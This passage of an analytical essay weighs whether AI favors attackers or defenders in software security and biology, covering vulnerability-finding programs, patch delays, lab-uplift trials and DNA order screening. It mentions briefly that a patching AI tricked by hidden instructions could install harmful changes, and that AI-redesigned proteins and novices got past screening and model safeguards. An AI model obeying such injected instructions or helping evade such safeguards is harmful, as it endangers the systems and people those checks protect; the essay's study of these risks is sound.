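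Discovery is still rising steeply, so under the model many programs are probably in the range where equal gains favor attackers. A few programs that defenders have searched thoroughly may be past the peak.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos, so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

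The 217 fixes are 0.6 percent of the 37,966 findings, but this understates how much the project has achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any repairs Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products using Mythos. Most of the findings also haven't reached anyone who could fix them. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 4,866 have been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, so maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of what they received. Even this may be too low, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

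Much of the delay comes from checking reports. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In February 2026 he ended its bug bounty after a flood of false AI-written reports. The reports have since become much better, but Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each one takes hours to days to judge, and that better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

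Many reports describe real bugs that don't affect security. Anthropic estimates that 94.2 percent of its findings are true positives. But of 34 published reports to curl from its open-source scanner, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, and have yet to assess nine. The scanner may do better on other programs, because curl is one of the most carefully examined in the world.

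Mozilla, by contrast, connected Claude to its existing automated testing system, and its engineers found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla owns the code, has tests to check each fix, and sends updates directly to users. Many open-source projects, however, have only a few volunteers and can't control which version of their code companies use.

The defender's p in the model should therefore be the chance of finding and fixing a flaw. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a DARPA contest in which AI found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 percent. If a defender patched 61 of 100 flaws and an attacker had a 77 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker could use about 30 of the 39 that remained. If the defender had patched all 77 flaws it found, the attacker could have used only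 about 18. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the example shows how many more flaws an attacker can use when the defender doesn't fix everything it finds.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The basic model assumes that the attacker's and defender's searches are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's claim that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws a defender fixes. They say the most sophisticated later study of rediscovery, by the research organization RAND, supports the claim but does not settle it. That evidence concerns people, who have different skills and habits. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might produce more similar results.

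Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Stenberg gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on curl. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Google already knew about one of the three flaws in XBOW's August exploit chain.

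This evidence shows some overlap but not how much. Duplicates were only 4.4 percent of Anthropic's findings, and some may be repeats within the ledger. Most of the known matches are between defenders, and a criminal group may use a different model, direct it at neglected code or deliberately look for flaws that common tools miss. A direct test would give two different AI models the same program and budget, then compare the exploitable flaws each one found.

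Delay is more dangerous when attackers' and defenders' tools find the same flaws. If an attacker's tool is likely to find a flaw next month, a bug report that sits in a queue for three months gives the defender little protection.

### How long a patch protects anyone

Carrier Management (2026) quotes an estimate from the security company Recorded Future that attackers took 24 hours on average to exploit a vulnerability in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. Cisco Talos describes a longer decline, from weeks or months to days or sometimes hours.

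The main cause may be that attackers learn from patches. Greig reports that Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using flaws that companies had already disclosed and patched, rather than to a surge in zero-days. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyze patches than to search for new flaws. This is the situation in the third row of the table.

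Faster attacks do the most harm to companies that used to patch quickly enough. When the average time attackers need to exploit a flaw falls from 72 hours to 24, a company that installs updates in two days goes from being a day ahead of the average attack to being a day behind it. A company that takes 14 days is only slightly worse off, because attackers now have 13 days to use the flaw instead of 11.

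### Organizations that patch slowly

Many organizations take months to install patches or never do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organizations. Some can't afford security staff, while others run equipment whose maker has gone out of business or no longer supplies updates. Hospitals and factories may postpone updates because a faulty one could stop their machines.

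As a result, old flaws remain useful to attackers for years. Zero Day Clock publishes data from decoy computers, which recorded attempts to exploit flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2022 during one week in September 2026.

Until recently, many of these organizations were safe because skilled attackers were scarce. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheap AI removes this protection. Suppose breaking into a small company takes $20,000 of expert labor and would earn a criminal $5,000. The attack would lose money, however many flaws the company has left open. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable without any new flaw, and access to the same AI doesn't help the company if it has nobody to use it.

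Defenders also need their tools to be reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors. A bad patch is more serious for a hospital than a crashed exploit is for a criminal, who can try again.

### Automated patching

AI could close much of this gap by writing, testing and installing patches itself. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines a network that continuously scans its own software and repairs each flaw it finds. An AI system would test each patch on a copy of the network before installing it, which addresses the main reason large organizations delay patching. Because attackers can never again use a flaw that has been fixed, such a network would give the defender a large advantage.

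Schneier expects new software to benefit most, because its developers can remove flaws before release. He is less optimistic about old software. He wrote in April that AI might not patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because fixing a flaw requires understanding more of the program. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, which is encouraging, but its engineers already knew the code. For devices that nobody can patch, Schneier suggests using AI to inspect incoming data and block attacks, though such a filter can miss attacks that a patch would have stopped.

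Two other obstacles are harder for better AI to overcome. Software makers generally control when their products receive security fixes, so customers who want to fix the software themselves may need different licenses and liability rules. Automatic patching systems are also attractive targets, because an attacker who tricked the AI with hidden instructions might get it to install a harmful change on every machine it protects.

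### Lohn's arguments on both sides

An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to use it against a live system, where defenders have other advantages. Lohn lists nine arguments that favor defenders and nine that favor attackers. Defenders design their networks, can monitor them, and outnumber the attackers. Attackers can choose when and whom to strike, and they face less bureaucracy. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

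CSET, the research center where Lohn works, says defenders could gain more from AI if it reliably did the tasks that now overwhelm them and they kept up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then take advantage of their ability to slow things down, for example by requiring a person to approve large data transfers, because an attacker's AI has to wait for that approval however fast it runs.

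Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what happens when AI lets attackers make huge numbers of genuinely different attempts. If each of n independent defenses fails with probability f, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − fⁿ)ᴺ.

Against ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Each additional defense offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, so nine more would offset more than a thousandfold increase.

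An attacker who learns from failure can defeat the defenses one at a time, as researchers can with Chrome's layers. In Lohn's model, detection restores the defender's advantage. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt. If the defender removes any attacker it notices and repairs the broken defenses, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of defenses reduces that chance to about 2 in 100 million.

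These results depend on independent defenses, and few organizations have 15 of them. They also don't apply to the search for flaws, because an attacker can examine a downloaded program for months without doing anything the defender could notice.

Relative speed matters even more. Suppose an attacker must pass ten defenses, and passing each one takes as long as the defender takes, on average, to detect an intruder. In Lohn's model, the chance of passing all ten undetected is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender doesn't, the chance rises to e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150. If both become twice as fast, each attack is no more likely to succeed, but the attacker has time for more attempts.

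### Giving defenders stronger models first

*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that how AI is developed and deployed can affect whether attackers or defenders benefit. Developers can try to favor defenders by giving them new models before anyone else, as Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak program do. According to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August. One is for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, and the other is for authorized researchers who need to find flaws and test exploits. Daybreak's specialized model completed about 95 percent of advanced offensive tasks in one set, compared with 2 percent or less for standard models.

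The 100-flaw model shows why a head start could help. Suppose both sides begin by finding 10 percent of the flaws, which leaves the attacker with 9 usable ones. If they improve together until they find 90 percent, the attacker's total peaks at 25 when both find 50 percent. If the defender gets to 90 percent first, the total falls to 1, then rises to 9 when the attacker catches up, so the defender avoids the peak. But if 30 percent of machines stay unpatched, the attacker will have an average of about 33 usable flaws per machine once it catches up, with or without the head start.

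Critics can object that the head start is too short. American models lead Chinese ones by only an estimated 90 days, but after nearly seven months maintainers had fixed only a small share of Glasswing's reports. Schneier adds that as people run powerful models on their own computers, AI companies will be less able to stop misuse by monitoring their customers.

Early access also favors the organizations that developers choose, often large companies that already have good security. A small water utility that can't repair flaws in its control system would gain little from a model that finds them. The utility depends on the equipment's maker to get access to the model, write a patch and help install it.

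The program also creates a stockpile of known flaws that could be stolen. More than 30,000 findings in Anthropic's ledger were still not public in November. Many may be harmless or wrong, but anyone who stole the details would have a large head start. Developers can reduce this risk by searching only as fast as maintainers can handle the results, or by paying people to check and fix them. Early access works best for products such as browsers, whose makers can find a flaw, repair it and update most users within days.

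## Why biology seems to offer defenders no comparable gap

Nobody can update the human body the way a browser maker updates its software. Pathogens exploit features that people share and can't replace. A new defense may take months to test and years to reach everyone. Greater intelligence might therefore help biological attackers more than defenders.

### What biology has instead of keys and patches

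| What helps defenders in computing | What biology has instead |
|---|---|
| Each user can have a different secret key | People share most of the features that pathogens use |
| Engineers can rewrite a program | People have to keep the bodies they have |
| A proof can cover every possible input | Nobody has an exact model of the body |
| A computer can run millions of tests a day | Tests on people take months |
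| Copying a patch costs almost nothing | Somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine |
| An attacker pays for every step of a key search | A pathogen copies itself, and it evolves |

AES encryption protects its users even though its design is public, because each user can pick a random key. A virus gets into a cell by attaching to molecules on the cell's surface. These molecules are much the same in everyone, so a virus that can infect one person can usually infect billions. Immune systems vary, which makes it harder for one pathogen to defeat them all, but nobody can increase that variety the way a user adds bits to a key.

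A vaccine is the closest thing biology has to a software patch. It trains the immune system to recognize a pathogen, but it leaves in place the molecules that the pathogen attaches to. A variant that differs enough that the immune system doesn't recognize it can still use those molecules to get in.

Proofs about the body aren't possible, because a proof needs exact rules to start from. Even computer hardware was hard to model exactly in the xv6 project, though people design it and write manuals for it. The body has no such manual, and biologists are still working out what many of its molecules do. The claim that a vaccine is safe and effective is therefore statistical and rests on trials.

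Those trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with computation. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 44,000 volunteers either their COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo, then waited for some of them to catch the disease, a wait that faster computers could not have shortened. After nearly four months there had been 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked.

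### Exponential growth on the attacker's side

Exponential growth helps the defender in encryption but the attacker in an epidemic. If each infected person infects R others, one case leads to R^g new cases in the gth round of infection. With R = 3, the 20th round would produce about 3.5 billion new cases, even if the attacker did nothing after causing the first one.

To stop this growth, defenders have to make a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population immune. If R is 3, that is two-thirds of people, or more than 5 billion worldwide. For measles, with an R of roughly 15, it is 93 percent. Defenders don't have to protect everyone, though, because the outbreak shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one other on average.

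Computer worms copy themselves too. The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had infected most of the vulnerable computers. But their owners could disconnect them, restart them to clear the worm from memory, and install a patch that Microsoft had released six months before. An infected person has no equivalent of a restart, and people can stay away from each other only for a limited time.

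Pathogens also change as they spread, without anyone directing them, which is why manufacturers have to update flu vaccines every year. Not every pathogen can escape its vaccine. Smallpox never did, but the World Health Organization did not declare it eradicated until 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner first tested the vaccine.

### How long a vaccine takes

In March 2024 a contestant at a hacking competition broke into Firefox, and Mozilla released a fix the next day. The COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest new vaccines ever made, took most of a year.

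| Date | Event | Days since the genome appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| July 27 | Moderna's 30,000-person trial begins | 198 |
| December 2 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
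| December 18 | The United States authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Governments shortened this largely by spending money. The US program committed about $18 billion, some of it for doses that companies manufactured before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. By comparison, Mozilla's repair took some engineers a day, and sending it to one more user cost almost nothing.

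Even after a vaccine was authorized, it was slow to reach many people. A year after Britain's authorization, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. By contrast, organizations that are slow to patch their software can usually at least get the patch.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in June 2021, aims to have vaccines ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Counted from the publication of the COVID-19 genome, the 100 days would have ended on April 20, 2020. By official counts, about 170,000 people had died of the disease by then, and about 1.5 million had died by the day Britain authorized a vaccine. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting the target and starting the vaccination campaign earlier would have prevented about 8 million deaths.

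Even 100 days is a long time when infections grow exponentially. If they double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days and about a thousand in 50. Halving the response time therefore reduces the outbreak about a thousandfold, and so does slowing the spread until infections double every ten days. Real epidemics grow less regularly because people change their behavior, but delay can still allow many more infections.

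In 2020, an AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved only two of the 342 days. The design was quick because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI could help them do more of this preparatory work by developing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. It might also pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. But regulators would still want data from human trials before approving a vaccine for billions of people.

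### RAND's five asymmetries

RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, concludes that biology currently favors the attacker. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the five asymmetries behind this judgment. Four favor the attacker:

- **Speed.** Pathogens multiply exponentially once someone releases them, while defenders have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
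- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions, and the spending never ends.
- **Threat surface.** An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, as well as the time and place. Defenders have to prepare for all of them everywhere.
- **Tolerance for failure.** An attacker can fail and try again, but a single success could be a catastrophe for the defender.

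The fifth, access to tools and knowledge, favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have money, laboratories and open scientific exchange, while an attacker has to work in secret. Turner thinks this advantage is slight and may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

RAND's study is qualitative. It describes broad asymmetries that have no common unit, so they can't be added up. It gives figures only for cost, and these suggest that the defender spends thousands of times as much as the attacker, much as in Anderson's bug hunt. The comparison is rough because the attacker's figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of secrecy, while much of the defender's spending also protects people from natural diseases.

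Tolerance for failure is the least convincing of the five. A failed experiment can set an attacker back by months, infect the people running it or alert the police. Defenders can also survive some failures, since many outbreaks die out or stay local.

Defenders have most of the laboratories, vaccine factories and trained staff, and this one advantage may last longer than the list suggests. These physical resources can't be copied the way a leaked AI model can, and they will matter more if AI gives both sides the same knowledge.

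### Amodei's version of the argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His reason, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, is that biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", while defense requires detection, vaccination and treatment. He also worries that AI could guide almost anyone through making a biological weapon, the way a PhD virologist might.

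Amodei doesn't expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" over a few years, with casualties that could reach the millions. He reasons that if AI enables millions of people to attack, even a tiny fraction who want to may be too many.

This argument is stronger than one about new pathogens because it doesn't require AI to discover anything. It depends on AI making ordinary people capable of difficult laboratory work, which researchers can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as unsettled, noting that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results are a good reason for caution, but they aren't evidence that the models provide such help.

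The blog The Course Correct quotes Amodei as allowing that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. It also objects to speaking of a single balance, since the answer depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. In one of its hypothetical examples, a country with a contagious weapon holds back because the disease would spread to its own people. A rival then seals the border to protect itself, which removes that restraint. The example shows a weakness in the general claim, because a pathogen's ability to spread on its own is a serious drawback for a government that cares who dies, even though it helps an attacker who doesn't.

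### Why attacking is hard too

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents but is not known to have injured anyone that way.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn from experience and find hard to put into words. A written method may leave out how a healthy sample looks or how gently to handle it. Even good scientists get results they can't explain. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes routine work with biological samples as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI built 100 routine tasks to measure how well AI agents interpret such data, partly because tests based on images from published papers may leave out these problems.

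Someone attacking software gets quick feedback, but a biological experiment may take days or weeks, and the cause of a failure is often unclear. Slow tests therefore hold back attackers as well as vaccine makers, but attackers don't have to show that anything is safe or persuade a regulator.

Evolution also imposes trade-offs. A mutation that helps a virus hide from the immune system may make it worse at entering cells, and a pathogen that quickly kills its hosts has less time to spread. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become the most common, because the rabbits that carried them lived longer and infected more rabbits. Many of these milder strains still killed more than 70 percent of ordinary rabbits. It is also unclear how far such trade-offs would limit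 someone who designed a pathogen.

### The trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models did very well on written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI. It was much less clear whether such models would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

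Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to both leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

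Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

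Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks, the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

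Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models helped, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

AI helped far more when novices worked only on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems and up to 13 hours to work on some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

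### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, suggests it is only partly true that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. That distinction is the natural way to reconcile these results, and if it held fully, attackers would face a barrier that a better chatbot couldn't remove.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at one task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. Many people in the AI group requested both right and wrong pieces, and their laboratory notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The original coding had counted these people among the 56 in the group who requested the right materials. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the bench rather than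 in choosing the DNA.

After correcting for this and for four people who used the wrong method, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the laboratory work was as high as 41 percent, not 21. This may overstate the novices' skill, since people who found the right plan were probably more capable than the rest. Still, the models had often given incorrect advice about a problem that required no manual skill.

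Mistakes of this kind are the easiest for better models to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious ones and handle badly written questions better. The original result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do now, but a new trial is needed to measure how much more they would achieve.

People with training may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers found flaws in even the best plans and judged none fully workable. The tests did not include laboratory work.

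SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also question how much protection inexperience offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which many people could learn. The novice trial gives this some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, a task its designers had expected to be difficult. But few finished the whole sequence, and they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

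### Attackers now and attackers later

Current evidence suggests that an untrained person is unlikely to make a dangerous pathogen just by asking an AI model. In August 2026, the lead author on a RAND report about preventing such attacks said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A trial of novices doesn't measure what skilled groups or governments could do with AI.

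Forecasters also think novices are only part of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. That is a large increase, but much less than fivefold, presumably because accidents, skilled attackers and the other obstacles to an attack also matter.

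Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns. It has handled only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and the study doesn't measure whether it would help a novice do anything dangerous. Still, the person who requests an experiment no longer needs the skill to perform it. The laboratory's operators could refuse suspicious requests, just as companies that make DNA can screen orders.

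A shortage of skilled attackers protects people only while it lasts, as small companies found when AI made hacking cheap. Defenders can't increase that shortage at will, the way they can lengthen an encryption key.

The test for a widening gap gives an uncertain answer in biology. Even if AI makes both sides better at planning, the attacker still has to run slow experiments, and the defender still has to run slow trials and then reach billions of people. Better planning alone would probably favor the attacker, who has fewer of these physical steps to complete. Faster laboratories and factories would help both sides, and might help the defender more, because defense requires so much testing and manufacturing.

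The argument that bodies are fixed and tests are slow applies most strongly to defenses that people have to develop after an attack begins. It applies less to defenses that are already in place and work on many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air. Improving a building's ventilation doesn't require changing anyone's body, and a filter can remove a virus from the air without being designed for that virus.

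## Biological defenses that come closest

A biological defense would resemble encryption if attackers had to increase their effort much faster than defenders to keep up. No defense available today gives people that advantage. Clean air comes closest, because it works without anyone identifying the pathogen and because even a modest cut in transmission can greatly slow an epidemic.

### Random immune receptors and tissue types

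The immune system already uses randomness. Each T cell or antibody-making cell carries receptors that fit certain molecular shapes. As the cell develops, it builds the gene for its receptor by joining DNA segments at random and adding or deleting letters at the joints. More receptors are possible than there are cells in the body, so even identical twins have largely different sets of receptors.

Each person has a random set of immune receptors, much as each user of a system might have a random encryption key. But the receptors are the defender's guesses about what a pathogen might look like, whereas an encryption key is something the attacker has to guess. When a receptor fits a pathogen, the cell carrying it multiplies. That takes days, during which a fast pathogen can do a lot of damage, and the pathogen may also change so that the receptor no longer fits.

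People's tissue types differ too. HLA molecules hold fragments of proteins on the surface of a cell, where T cells check them for signs of infection. *Evolution and Diversity of the Human Leukocyte Antigen (HLA)* counts more than 7,000 variants of the HLA genes, and each tissue type displays a different set of fragments. A pathogen that has evolved to hide from one person's T cells may therefore have to adapt again in the next person.

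Pathogens still get through, partly because many people share the common variants. *The importance of immune gene variability (MHC) in evolutionary ecology and conservation* gives the example of HLA-A11, which protects people against Epstein-Barr virus only in populations where the variant is rare. Where it is common, local strains of the virus have a mutation that keeps HLA-A11 from displaying the viral fragments that T cells respond to most strongly.

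HIV often escapes T cells within a single infection. According to *Human Leukocyte Antigens and HIV Type 1 Viral Load*, an escape mutation that does the virus little harm can become universal in a population. One that weakens the virus tends to disappear when it reaches people with other HLA types.

Even if all 7,000 variants were equally common, choosing one at random would be like using a 13-bit key that nobody can lengthen. Viral replication can also amount to testing many guesses at once, since an untreated person with HIV produces billions of virus particles a day.

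### Bacteria with a changed genetic code

Cells read genes three letters at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and three mean "stop". Nearly all living things use the same code, so a virus's genes work in its host's cells. Most amino acids have several codons, which lets engineers eliminate some codons without changing any proteins.

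Britain's Medical Research Council announced Syn61, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that uses only 61 codons, in 2019. As Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism*, its makers replaced two codons for the amino acid serine, and one stop codon, with synonyms throughout the genome. They then deleted the genes for the molecules that read those three codons. When a virus infects the modified bacterium, protein production stalls wherever the virus's genes use one of those codons.

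Against blind evolution, this defense has an exponential advantage something like encryption's. Suppose one virus particle in a million has the right change at any given codon. Then one in 10^12 has the right changes at two codons, and one in 10^60 at ten. A virus that needs all ten changes before it can reproduce will almost certainly never get them by chance.

However, some viruses carry genes for their own transfer RNAs (tRNAs), the molecules that read codons and supply the matching amino acids. A single tRNA gene can make a missing codon readable everywhere it appears. *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer* (Nyerges et al., 2023) showed that such viruses can reproduce in *E. coli* that lacks three codons.

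The remedy is to reassign the missing codons to different amino acids. If the cell reads a former serine codon as leucine, its tRNAs compete with the virus's, and the virus's proteins end up full of errors. The bacterium's own genes don't use that codon, so its proteins are unaffected.

Zürcher and colleagues measured this resistance by spreading bacteria on plates, adding diluted virus and counting the clear spots where the virus had killed them. They also infected liquid cultures and measured how much virus was present a day later. The new code alone stopped viruses that carried their own tRNAs, but the bacteria didn't need it to survive. After repeated regrowth, they lost both the new code and their resistance. Bacteria with an essential gene written in the new code kept both.

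The study raised the number of possible codes from 16 to 60, although many of the new ones work less well. Sixty choices amount to a key of about 6 bits, and anyone with a sample of the bacterium could read its code directly. A virus's genome is much shorter than a bacterium's, so rewriting the virus to match would probably take less work than recoding the bacterium did. The mismatch between their codes therefore protects the bacterium against natural viruses but not against viruses made by a capable designer.

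Syn57, a later strain, goes further by doing without six amino-acid codons and a stop codon. Robertson, Rehm and colleagues made about 100,000 codon changes to build it, as they describe in *Escherichia coli with a 57-codon genetic code*. Particle.news' *E. coli Strain Engineered With Record-Compressed 57-Codon Genome* reports that it grows about four times more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*, and that its makers have not yet removed the tRNAs for the unused codons. Until they do, viruses can still use those codons.

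Ochre, a strain from Yale, has one stop codon instead of three, mainly so that engineers can use the other two to add artificial amino acids to proteins. Its makers built it from an older strain with one codon removed. *Genetic Code Expansion* describes the older strain's resistance to viruses as substantial but incomplete. It initially took 60 percent longer to double in number than its parent, according to *Expanding the genetic code*.

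Even changes that leave every protein the same can kill a cell. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* describes overcoming the lethal effects of 62,007 codon swaps and 11,108 other edits in another 57-codon design. AI might reduce trial and error by predicting such problems.

Engineers can build one bacterial genome and grow a whole population from a single cell that carries it, but nobody can replace the genome in all of a living person's trillions of cells. *Multiplex base editing to convert TAG into TAA codons* proposes recoding human cells, but only to produce virus-resistant cell lines for laboratories. Such cell lines could still be valuable. In 2009 a virus contaminated the hamster cells that the drug company Genzyme used in production, causing shortages of two medicines for rare diseases.

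### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. This works well when a dangerous protein has a familiar sequence, but proteins with very different sequences can have the same shape and function. A protein 100 amino acids long has about 10^130 possible sequences, so nobody can list all the harmful ones. Screeners therefore have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

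Recognizing a dangerous sequence can be harder than designing one. A designer needs only one sequence that performs the intended function, while a screener has to recognize every sequence that does. Attackers and defenders face the same imbalance when they search for software bugs. The designer still needs laboratory tests to learn whether a design works, but the screener also has to let legitimate research through. If one order in a million is dangerous and the screening software wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each dangerous order.

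Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether proteins redesigned by AI could evade screening, and helped repair the screening software, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. In a preliminary test in 2023, nearly all the redesigned sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). The team's earlier report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average detection rate of 97 percent after the repairs. That figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

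The repaired tools still missed 3 percent of those variants on average. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert raised the harder problem of predicting which proteins that don't yet exist would be dangerous. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA maker that took part in the study, concludes that companies have to keep testing their tools against new designs.

Defenders can update screening like any other software, an advantage vaccines lack. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the repair took ten months and reached DNA companies around the world. But every improvement in design tools may require another repair, so screening doesn't give defenders a lasting lead.

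Companies can also check who is ordering, and an unfamiliar sequence does not help a customer pass that check. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, describes checks on buyers of DNA-making equipment as a further layer of control.

### Cleaning the air

A HEPA filter captures at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 microns wide, the size most likely to get through. It needs no update when a new pathogen appears.

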